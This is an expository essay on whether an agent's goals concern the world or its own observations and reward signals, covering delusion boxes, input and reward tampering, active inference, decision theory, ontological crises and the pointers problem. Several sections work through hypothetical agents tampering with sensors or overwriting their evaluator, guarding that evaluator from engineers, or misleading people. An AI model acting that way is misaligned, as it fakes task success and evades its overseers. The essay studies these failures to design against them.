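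In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history to infer a model of the environment, and then applies its utility function to the states of that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but is confident are in the kitchen and, since he can't hear them, are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. When he watches a film, he knows that it is make-believe, so he uses what he sees to update his model of the story, not his model of the real world.

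In Hibbard's formula, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here q is the model that best explains the history, and z is one possible sequence of the model's internal states. The agent scores each sequence as an account of what may have happened and weights the score by how likely that sequence is. A robot that is 95% sure it has hit the tank gives its history a utility of 0.95, whatever its camera shows.

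Hibbard tested the idea on two small examples. One amounts to guessing whether a coin, tossed every four steps, shows heads or tails. At each step, the agent gets a utility of 1 if its guess matches the coin and 0 otherwise. It can see the coin, but it can also use a delusion box to set its own observation to heads or tails.

If the agent watches the coin, it guesses correctly on the three steps in four when nobody tosses the coin and half the time on the step when someone does, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875. Leaving the box on would hide the coin and lower the average to 0.5, so the agent doesn't do it. If the utility function had compared the guess with the observation instead, the agent could have made the observation match every guess and scored 1.

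This agent wants accurate observations only as long as they help it choose well. It needs to see the coin only once after each toss, so it would lose nothing by using the box for the other steps. Hibbard notes a similar exception for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and no longer needs to look.

With the same change, the blue-shooting robot's planner scores the world states it predicts instead of the images, so the robot now chooses to shoot the tank behind it, which scores 0.95. The score for tinting the lens falls from 0.97 to 0.10, because the robot's model predicts that the laser would then usually hit something that isn't blue.

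The engineers can't simply reuse the old evaluator, because it accepts only images. They need a rule that identifies hits in the robot's model, and the robot may not have learned that model yet. Hibbard suggests starting with a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. His method therefore requires designers to know something about the environment in advance.

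### Tampering with what the reward function sees

Everitt and colleagues treat the delusion box as input tampering, in which an agent changes how its observations relate to the facts that matter for its task in a way its designers did not intend. Turning a camera changes what it shows, but this isn't tampering because designers expect it. A self-driving car tampers if it exploits a bug to make its GPS report that it has arrived, and then stops driving.

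This problem arises in a version of the rocks and diamonds world where the agent sees only four tiles at a time and its reward depends on how many diamonds it last saw in the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

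An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason not to cover the lens, because it also needs the camera to navigate. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one and still see. Giving the reward function its own sensor may therefore make tampering more attractive, even though it looks like a safeguard.

One remedy is a history-based reward, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed, not just the latest observation. In the gridworld, the reward function could give reward only if the agent steps up once, moves right and then stops, which brings in the real diamond. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably completes the task. But a designer who knew exactly which moves to reward could just program them, so a useful reward function has to reward success by routes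 the designer hasn't thought of.

An evaluator that read the whole record of the robot's actions could still ignore any blue that appeared after the command to tint the lens. It could also give credit for the tank if earlier images showed where the tank was and the record showed the robot aiming there. Dewey's observation-utility agents score whole histories, so they needn't tint the lens if their utility function makes good use of the record.

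The other remedy is a belief-based reward, which applies Hibbard's idea to reinforcement learning. The reward function takes the agent's belief about the world state as input, and observations matter only because they keep that belief accurate. A belief summarizes the history and can't contain more information than the history does, so a history-based reward could in principle do everything a belief-based one can. The advantage of using the belief is that the agent has already interpreted the history.

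A belief-based reward works only if the reward function decodes the agent's belief correctly. If it doesn't, the agent can earn reward by getting into a belief state that the function decodes wrongly. How an agent encodes its beliefs may also change as it learns. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One version of its model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first version would decode the second as 90% confidence in state 2.

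An agent that takes changes to its model into account may have a reason to preserve its current model, just as it may with its reward function. An agent that ignores these changes has no incentive to influence them, provided that its reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Engineers who want to improve the model then have to update the reward function to match.

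### Whether an agent can maximize what it never observes

Critics of these designs object that an agent cannot maximize something it does not observe. A commenter on Heinisch's post asked how a machine could distinguish real utility from apparent utility when it has only sensory data.

If "maximize" means choosing the action with the best expected result, the objection fails. The robot can choose to fire at the tank based on a belief about where the tank is and a prediction of where the beam will go, without needing to see the laser hit. People often make choices like this. Someone who leaves a key under the doormat can be trying to let a guest in, even if they will be on a plane when the guest arrives and will never learn whether the guest got in.

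Hibbard's other example, which is mathematical, supports the point less strongly than it seems to. The environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent observes two of them, and its utility depends on matching the third. It can predict the third because that variable always has the value the first had one step earlier. But the second variable repeats the third's value one step later, so the agent can then check its guess. The shot at the tank is a clearer case because the robot can choose it even if it never turns around to look.

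The objection is stronger for learning. The forecast of 0.95 has to be based on evidence, such as earlier images of the tank and the results of shots the robot could see. If the robot's aim was worse behind it than in front, it could not learn this without looking. Everitt and colleagues identify a related problem for agents that learn their models by predicting future observations. Training encourages such a model to represent something only if some possible future observation could reveal it. The hit meets this condition if the robot could turn around and see burn marks on the tank, even if it never does.

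An agent can therefore pursue things it will never check, but training it to pursue things it could never get evidence about is much harder.

### Delusions the agent doesn't recognize

A model-based utility function removes an agent's incentive to deceive itself knowingly, but the agent can still be wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. As he says, this is a much simpler failure than wireheading, but an agent's mistakes can also lead it into a delusion.

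Suppose the robot finds a bottle of blue dye and mistakes it for lens cleaner. It expects a clean lens to raise its chance of hitting blue things from 0.80 to 0.90, so it wipes the lens with the liquid and accidentally tints it blue. Its chance of hitting something blue falls to 0.10, but almost every image now shows a hit. If the robot trusts these images, it will believe that the cleaning worked even better than expected.

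Whether the robot can discover the mistake depends on its model. In Hibbard's coin example, the agent learns during training that the coin and its observation are different things. It turns the box on for a step or two, changes what it sees, and turns the box off. The observation goes back to what it was, so something outside the observation must have kept the coin's value. The robot could learn about tinted lenses in the same way, by putting on a blue filter and taking it off.

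This test requires a delusion that the agent can switch off. If the dye is permanent, or if the lens was already blue when the robot was first switched on, the robot may never see the contrast. It could still find other evidence, for example by measuring the wavelength of the light with another instrument. But if its training never separated blue things from blue images, its model may represent only the images. The planner would then tint the lens even though it was judging its model of the world, as designed.

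### Perceptual control theory

Some theories of behavior accept that organisms' goals are about their own perceptions. Powers (1973), the founder of perceptual control theory, wrote, "Behavior is the process by which organisms control their input sensory data."

*Control blindness* illustrates the theory with a person adjusting a shower. The nervous system compares a signal representing the water temperature with a reference signal for the temperature the person wants. The difference is an error signal, which drives the hand that turns the tap. Turning it changes the perceived temperature, and the loop continues until the error is small. If someone elsewhere in the house turns on a tap, the hand moves again and the water feels as it did before. The theory explains well how people get steady results by constantly changing what they do.

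*To Mix or Not To Mix* distinguishes the theory from ordinary engineering in two ways. The theory applies the same kind of loop to everything living things do, from keeping a steady body temperature to maintaining a satisfying relationship. It also places the reference inside the organism, whereas a human operator sets the target of an engineered control system. Researchers still use the theory, and *Living Control Systems*, for example, uses it to explain the behavior of honey bees.

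The theory doesn't support pinyaka's claim about verdicts. The closest thing to a verdict in the loop is the error signal, but the theory says organisms control the perception. The error moves the hand, which turns the tap and doesn't interfere with the comparison.

For a simple loop, Powers's description is accurate. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat's sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. The thermostat keeps its sensor reading steady, and it keeps the room warm only when that reading matches the room's temperature.

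It is less clear that this is all that people do. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* argues for the general claim. A living system needs to keep certain quantities in its environment at the right level, but it can only infer them through perception, so controlling a quantity amounts to keeping the matching sensory input at the desired level. This holds as long as the input keeps tracking the quantity. Someone who knows that their hand is numb will check a baby's bathwater with a thermometer instead of by touch, because they want the water to be safe.

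A defender of the theory can reply that this person is controlling a more complex perception, that the water is safe. This is a reasonable use of the word, since the theory covers perceptions as abstract as the state of a relationship. But "perception" then includes what the person believes, and the theory no longer shows that people aim at sensory input. The remaining dispute is whether the person would be equally content to get the belief another way, such as from a pill that made them sure the water was safe. A person who plans ahead can foresee that the pill would leave the baby in hot water and refuse it for that reason, while a loop that only reacts to present error does not predict the pill's effects.

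### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent's goals are part of the model it uses to predict its observations. According to *Scaling active inference* (2019), the model encodes these goals as "prior preferences", which give high probability to the observations the agent favors. The agent then acts to make its observations fit these expectations.

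An active inference agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) divides this quantity into risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how much the agent's predicted observations differ from its preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, let q be the predicted probability and p the preferred one. The risk is

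q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where a term that starts with 0 counts as 0. The risk is 0 when the prediction matches the preference exactly. Suppose the blue-shooting robot has a preferred probability of 0.95 for hits. Its engineers can define a hit either as an image of a hit or as a real one. Once the robot has chosen one of the four actions, each state produces a definite image, so ambiguity is 0 and the robot picks the action with the lowest risk.

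| Action | Risk if it prefers images of hits | Risk if it prefers real hits |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot a blue thing in view | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Tint the lens blue and fire anywhere | 0.05 | 2.38 |
| Overwrite the verdict | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Shoot a known blue target out of view | 3.00 | 0 |

Like the earlier designs, the robot tints its lens if its preferences are about images and shoots the tank if they are about the world. Ambiguity does not deter the robot from tinting the lens, because a lens that always shows a hit makes the image certain even though it hides whether the tank was hit.

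Active inference does give the robot some reason to prefer shooting without tinting the lens. *Scaling active inference* divides expected free energy differently, into how well the expected observations fit the agent's preferences and how much information the agent expects to gain. The robot can see whether a shot in view has hit, but it learns nothing from a shot through the tinted lens. If the preferred probability of seeing a hit is below about 0.92, the expected information gain is enough to make the robot shoot at a blue thing in view. A stronger preference outweighs the information gain, and the robot tints the lens. Like Ring and Orseau's knowledge agent, the robot resists delusion to the extent that it values information.

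The theory doesn't require preferences about observations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) allows preferences about either states or observations, and finds several formulas for expected free energy in the literature, but no clear original definition from which the others follow. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) lists preferences about observations, preferences about the agent's internal states, and rewards used as preferences. It notes that artificial agents have rarely used the first kind, because detailed observations such as camera images are hard to match.

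*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) associates preferences about observations with agents that can see only part of the world state, and preferences about states with agents that can see all of it. The two kinds of preference are equivalent for an agent that sees everything. The choice between them matters for an agent like the robot, which has a tank behind it and a lens it can tint, and the convention gives this kind of agent preferences about the image.

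## What utility is about in decision theory

The designer of an active inference agent has to decide whether its preferences concern images or the world. Decision theory, the general theory of rational choice, leaves the same decision open. In its three best-known versions, utility is only a way to represent what the agent prefers. The phrase "maximizes utility" can wrongly suggest that utility is a substance the agent collects. If it were, and the agent's evaluator were its source, the evaluator's verdict would be the obvious thing to want.

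### Measuring preference with lotteries

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, published their version of utility theory in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains their method with three holiday destinations. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strong these preferences are, someone offers you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and changes the odds until you don't mind whether you get the lottery or a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

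The scale could also run from 1 to 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, so neither 0.75 nor 4 is an amount of something you get by going to Bangkok.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has such a utility function exactly when its preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are never circular. If it ranks B between A and C, it considers some lottery over A and C exactly as good as B. If it prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same third prize into both with the same probability does not change that preference.

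Many people break the last condition. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, there are 100 numbered tickets. People often prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing, but also prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the rest pay nothing to one in which 34 pay $2,400 and the rest pay nothing. The only difference between the two choices is that 66 of the tickets pay $2,400 under either option in the first and nothing under either option in the second. No assignment of utilities to the prizes produces both preferences, so these people have no utility function over the prizes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. They can still enjoy their winnings, so utility can't be the same thing as enjoyment.

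The theorem places no limit on what the outcomes are. For the blue-shooting robot, one outcome could be a hit and another a verdict of "true", and the mathematics would be the same. The utilities also don't have to be sums of signals that the agent receives along the way. The reward hypothesis, which says that every goal can be expressed as such a sum, is a separate claim.

### Savage's "states of the person"

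Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known odds. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to people who have to estimate the odds themselves. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of someone finishing an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl makes a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Using the saucer avoids that risk but leaves a saucer to wash.

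An act f assigns a consequence f(s) to each possible state s of the world, and its expected utility is

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s)

The probabilities belong to the states, such as the egg being rotten, and the utilities belong to the consequences, such as having no omelet.

Savage remarks that consequences might be called "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". This makes more sense as a distinction between what people care about, the consequence, and what they are unsure about, the state of the world, than as one between what is inside and outside the person. Just before the remark, Savage lists what consequences can involve, including money, health, the well-being of others, the will of God, and "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". On its own, the remark seems to put everything an agent can want inside the agent, which for the robot would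 mean its images or its verdicts, but the well-being of others isn't inside the person.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the description of a consequence must include everything that affects its value to the agent. For someone who likes lemonade better in hot weather, "lemonade on a hot day" and "lemonade on a cold day" are separate consequences.

An engineer who lists the robot's only possible consequences as "the evaluator returns true" and "the evaluator returns false" has made the verdict the goal before assigning any numbers. No utility function over these two can express a preference for real hits, because an accurate verdict and an overwritten one are the same consequence.

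### Hits and verdicts as separate propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did away with the division between states and consequences. In his theory, which he developed in the 1960s alongside work by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, people have both beliefs and desires about propositions, meaning claims that can be true or false. An act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, defines the desirability of a proposition A as the utility the agent expects if A is true:

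des A = E(u | A)

To calculate it, one lists the different ways A could be true and averages their utilities, weighting each by its probability given A.

"The laser hits a blue thing" and "the evaluator returns true" are different propositions, so each has its own desirability. Suppose the robot is about to shoot and nobody has tampered with anything. The table gives illustrative probabilities for the four possible cases, along with the utilities for a robot that values only hits and for one that values only the evaluator returning true.

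| Case | Probability | Utility if only hits matter | Utility if only verdicts matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, and the evaluator returns true | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Hit, but the evaluator returns false | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Miss, but the evaluator returns true | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Miss, and the evaluator returns false | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

For the robot that values hits, a hit has a desirability of 1 and a true verdict has a desirability of 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92, because 92% of true verdicts accompany hits. For the robot that values verdicts, a true verdict has a desirability of 1 and a hit has a desirability of 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. Both robots would welcome news of either a hit or a true verdict, which helps explain why people find the two goals hard to tell apart.

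Overwriting the verdict instead of shooting has a desirability of 0 for the robot that values hits and 1 for the robot that values verdicts.

A proposition's desirability can change even if the agent's values don't. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz points out that when a proposition can be true in two ways, its desirability rises as the better way becomes more likely. Suppose the robot that values hits comes to believe that half of all true verdicts come from an overwritten evaluator with no shot fired. The desirability of a true verdict then falls from 0.92 to 0.46. To separate an agent's values from its beliefs, Schwarz looks at propositions that are as specific as possible. In the table, these are the four cases, whose utilities haven't changed.

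Philosophers often describe desirability as news value, or how welcome it would be to learn that something is true. The news that a friend has recovered is valuable because of the recovery, so this description doesn't imply that the agent wants to receive good news.

But the description does point to a real difficulty. Jeffrey discusses the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but that a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. With Jeffrey's figures, a smoker who believes this has a 9.3% chance of cancer given that they continue and a 2.5% chance given that they quit. Quitting is better news, even though on this hypothesis it doesn't prevent cancer. Jeffrey replies that such a smoker is mostly trying to discover what their genes have already made them likely to do, so this isn't a normal decision. Other philosophers have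 changed the theory to count only what an act causes. The dispute doesn't affect the overwritten verdict, which neither causes a hit nor gives the robot any reason to expect one.

Decision theory therefore doesn't support pinyaka's claim that the verdict is what an intelligent agent really wants. A robot that maximizes expected utility has consistent preferences, and those preferences can be about hits. But the theory also gives no reason to call a robot irrational for preferring a positive verdict above everything else, because that preference can meet all of its conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Engineers who don't want a robot to put the verdict first have to give it different preferences, because better reasoning won't change the ones it has.

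### The verdict as an event and as an output

"The evaluator returns true" can mean either that a memory cell physically enters the state that stands for "true", or that the evaluator's program, E, gives the answer "true" for a certain image. Similarly, someone could rewire a pocket calculator's display to show 5 whenever a person enters 2 + 2, but the sum would still be 4.

A robot that wants the physical event still has a preference about the world. The part of the world it cares about is a few transistors inside its own case, and it can get what it wants by overwriting them. Describing it as a robot that wants "only its own output" makes it seem more detached from the world than it is, because it may have to protect those transistors from engineers, rust and power cuts.

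If a robot's goal is for E to return "true" for the images it receives, overwriting memory doesn't help, just as rewiring a calculator doesn't change arithmetic. The robot that judges its plans with its present evaluator has this goal.

Pinyaka's phrase "a return value of true" fits both meanings, but the corollary about making success easier fits only one. Rewriting the evaluator's criterion doesn't help a robot whose goal refers to E itself, because the rewritten evaluator is a different program.

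An agent could also have a goal about the formal output of its own decision-making. Someone might want, for its own sake, to be a person who would decide to refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. This goal isn't about any particular brain event either, although the person needs a brain to deliberate.

### Direction of fit

A belief and a goal can be about the same thing, such as a blue target with a burn mark on it, but they differ in what should change when they don't match the world. A belief should change to match the world, just as a mapmaker should correct a map that shows a bridge that isn't there. An agent with a goal should change the world to match the goal, just as builders should build a bridge that is in the architect's plan but isn't there yet. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit".

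An agent that lowers its goal until it is met changes the goal to fit the world, rather than the world to fit the goal. Suppose the builders stop halfway across the river and the architect erases the other half of the bridge from the plan. The plan now describes the bridge accurately, but it only records what the builders did and no longer guides their work. A robot that changes its criterion from "the laser is hitting a blue thing" to "the laser is on" has done the same thing.

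People do sometimes have good reasons to lower their goals. The architect may learn that the town only needs a pier. The bridge was then a means to something else, and a new belief about what the town needs has changed the plan. Pinyaka's monk may have discovered that difficult ambitions weren't making life better. In both cases the change serves a further goal, which would not be true if a terminal goal changed only because it was unmet.

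The difference is easy to miss when an agent aims to reduce the gap between a desired state and the actual one. Someone in a cold room can close the gap between the thermostat's setting and the room's temperature by turning the dial down, but this doesn't warm the room.

In decision theory, an agent's probabilities change with the evidence while its utility function stays the same, so the formulas keep beliefs and goals separate. This separation fails if the agent learns that the things its utility function refers to don't exist.

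### When the model is wrong

Wei Dai's robot, which models the world as a flat grid of colored cells and assigns negative utility to blue ones, could lose its goal in this way. If it learned some physics, it would find that the world has depth and contains no cells, and that the color a thing appears to have depends on its surface, the light and the eye. Its utility function, which is defined over colored cells, would then have nothing to apply to.

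The robot could replace "blue cells" with surfaces that reflect mostly blue light, with the blue light itself, or with images that a camera records as blue. These usually occur together, so we can't tell from the robot's past behavior which one it should choose. A robot that tries to eliminate blue surfaces would leave a blue hologram alone. If it tries to eliminate blue light, it would destroy the projector, and if it tries to eliminate blue images, it could cover its camera.

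One reply to Dai was that the robot has no use for the question of what it "actually wants". People can say they aren't sure and would like to think about it, but this robot has no part that could do that. The reply may be right about the robot, but it doesn't help an engineer who is about to install a better model of the world and has to decide what the robot will shoot at afterwards.

De Blanc (2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model contains. De Blanc imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. A model-based utility function applies to the states of the agent's model, so it can run into this problem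 whenever the agent replaces that model.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining utility over observations, as AIXI's designer did, because the set of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc rejects this because builders care about an agent's effects on its environment, and the agent may try to manipulate any signal that stands in for those effects. Defining utility over the world avoids that incentive, but the definition can stop making sense when the agent learns more.

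De Blanc's alternative is to translate the utility function from the old model into the new one. The translation φ matches each state s of the new model with a state t of the old one, or divides it among several. The new utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted in that way:

u_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · u_old(t)

To choose φ, the agent also looks for a translation ψ in the opposite direction and tries to make each model able to stand in for the other. Let T be the table of probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another, and A the table of probabilities of each observation in each state. The agent wants

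ψ · T_old · φ ≈ T_new, for every action

A_old · φ ≈ A_new

and the same with the models swapped. The first line means that the agent can start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict what an action will do there, translate the result back, and get nearly the prediction that the new model gives directly. The second means that matching states should lead the agent to expect the same observations. De Blanc measures any mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

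De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. A computer searched for good translations ten times from random starting points. The best translation matched each end of the new model with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect.

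The same translation works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position, that position would get a utility of 1 and the middle position about 0.5, although it isn't obvious that the middle position should get more than 0.

Because the method compares observations, it can also bring back the problem that de Blanc wanted to avoid. Suppose the robot's old model has a single state called "hit", and its new model separates real hits from fakes. If real and fake hits produce the same observations and the robot's actions have the same effects in both, the best translation will match both with "hit" and give both full utility. The old utility function did not distinguish them, so a translation based only on the structure of the models cannot favor real hits.

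De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, it assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and it takes too much computation for large models.

People seldom have this trouble when theories of physics change. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that this is because everything people value belongs to high-level models of the world, which contain things like tables and chairs. We can therefore keep our values even when we completely change our minds about what tables are made of. Similarly, if the robot's goal is about blue bottles, the robot can keep that goal when it adopts a new theory of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what should happen when the high-level model turns out to be wrong.

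### The pointers problem

The difficulty is greater if one agent has the goal and another has the better model. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone values by asking them to rank possible worlds shown in pictures. In one world, a genocide takes place in a country that gets little attention. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as one without it. In other worlds, mass graves appear in pictures of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

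The AI has learned the person's estimate of how good each world is, when it should have learned what makes a world good. The latter is hard to define, because the things people value are mostly latent variables, meaning parts of their world model that they infer and don't observe directly. Other people's happiness is an example. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out whether the friend is.

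Wentworth's hardest example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI could do to help. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

The AI can't solve this by adopting the person's model, which may make bad predictions. A premodern person's model might not include genetic engineering, for example. But if the AI uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the things the person cares about.

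Trees are an easier case. Wentworth points out that examining one tree tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognize the same pattern. "The laser hits a blue thing" is probably closer to trees than to ghosts, although Dai's robot shows that even "blue" needs some interpretation.

People's choices aren't enough to identify their values either. If none of your choices affects a certain stranger, your choices can't show how much you care about the stranger's happiness. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) connects this with Savage's theorem, which derives a utility function from an agent's preferences among all possible assignments of consequences to states, including many that make no sense and that nobody could face. An agent's actual decisions reveal only a tiny sample of these preferences.

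Demski also considers the objection that if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to worry about whether they are happy. He therefore imagines a person whose whole morality, including honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives, is based on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, the person could keep these values without the old explanation, give them all up, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. They might not trust their first reaction. An AI that predicted this reaction perfectly still wouldn't have predicted what the person would value after careful thought.

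His other example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people could understand only the first model, while an AI used only the second. The AI might know much more about how to help, but its model would contain nothing called "depression" to reduce. One bad response would be for the AI to convince people that depression had been cured. Translating between the two models, as de Blanc proposed for a single agent, might help, but Demski notes that there may be no good translation.

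He proposes that the AI use models that people believe track what they care about. Someone may trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory, as long as they believe the psychiatrist's estimates track the truth. If the AI aimed only to make its estimates agree with people's own, it could succeed by misleading them.

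This keeps the goal about the depression itself rather than anyone's opinion of it, even though no one can define depression in the AI's terms. But it relies on people judging expertise well, and an AI could gain their trust without deserving it. Demski treats manipulating people as a mostly separate problem that would remain even if the two models matched.

### Goal-models

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questions whether utility functions are the right way to describe goals. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he suggests that a goal is the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He admits the idea is still undeveloped, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

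Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function has to score every possible state of the world, so in practice it tends to depend on simple features, such as how much of each product people consume. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to score every cathedral that falls short of that ideal. Instead, the architect keeps making changes that bring the building closer to it. A rocket homing in on a target similarly corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

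This description fits an agent that is close to its goal. A high-school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer toward it directly, and has to compare whole plans by their chances of success. Ngo suggests that people make even these choices by steering, because they pick goals and plans that fit their idea of who they are.

One commenter thought goal-models would help with ontological crises. A goal-model can describe how the parts of a goal relate and why they matter. If one part turns out not to exist, the agent can use the rest to repair the goal. Demski's believer in ghosts would have more information for this repair if their goal included reasons why honesty pleased the ancestors than if it only assigned a number to each state of the world.

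Goal-models have drawbacks too. Ngo doubts that it makes sense to ask an artist what chance of one cathedral is worth a given chance of another. An agent that can't answer such questions fails von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition. It also has no clear way to choose between a safe plan for a decent result and a risky plan for an excellent one. The blue-shooting robot doesn't need these comparisons as long as every shot is either a hit or a miss. If the engineers also want it to value partial hits, it needs some way to weigh them against the risk of missing.

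Ngo considers it an advantage that an agent with a goal-model can be closer to its goal or farther from it. But the distance between a belief and a goal doesn't determine which should change to match the other, so the model also needs a direction of fit. For example, Ngo says that people adjust their lives to match identities such as "I'm a good person", but also avoid evidence that might contradict those identities. Avoiding the evidence makes the belief fit the goal without making anyone a better person.

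Another commenter described the decision transformer, a simple program that works somewhat like this. It learns to predict what happens in recordings of agents, such as video-game players. To play, it predicts what a player who eventually wins would do next, and takes that action. It does fairly well without any utility or reward function, although it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win. If engineers trained one on recordings of the blue-shooting robot and used the evaluator's verdicts to mark the successes, it would learn to imitate the shots through a tinted lens along with the real hits.

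## What reward is in reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning depends on a reward, though a decision transformer can act without one. If the evaluator issues the reward, the reward is the verdict, and pinyaka's claim becomes that reinforcement-learning agents ultimately want reward. The field's usual definitions seem to support this. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe rewards as numbers that the agent seeks to maximize over time.

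### Where the agent ends

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the book's third chapter, divides every problem into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so the environment usually includes parts of the body, such as a robot's motors and sensors or a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs.

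They also put the computation of reward outside the agent, even if the hardware that does it is inside the robot's case, because the reward defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's absolute control. The agent may still know exactly how the reward is computed, just as someone can know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

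Placing the evaluator outside the agent doesn't put it out of the robot's reach. The robot's motors are also outside the agent, and the robot can move them. If an available action overwrites the evaluator's output, it counts like any other action that leads to reward, and the policy that receives the most reward will include it. Sutton and Barto's rule describes what a well-posed task requires, but engineers still have to build a robot that meets the requirement.

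*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) divides the environment into an external environment, which is the world around the body, and an internal environment, which is the part of the body outside the decision-maker. All reward comes from the internal environment. For the blue-shooting robot, a blue bottle is part of the external environment and a built-in evaluator is part of the internal one.

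The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convenience. Jiang (2019) notes in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that engineers can treat the same preprocessing step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and that basic quantities such as the value of a state depend on which they choose. An account of the robot's goal shouldn't depend on that choice.

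### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. This idea has worked well in practice. For example, researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion, and to escape from mazes by giving a reward of −1 for every step spent inside. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only what they want achieved, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them even if it loses the game.

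The hypothesis is about how we can describe goals, and it could be true even if no agent wanted reward. Similarly, a carpenter who wants a longer table can give the length in inches, but inches are only the unit used to describe what the carpenter wants.

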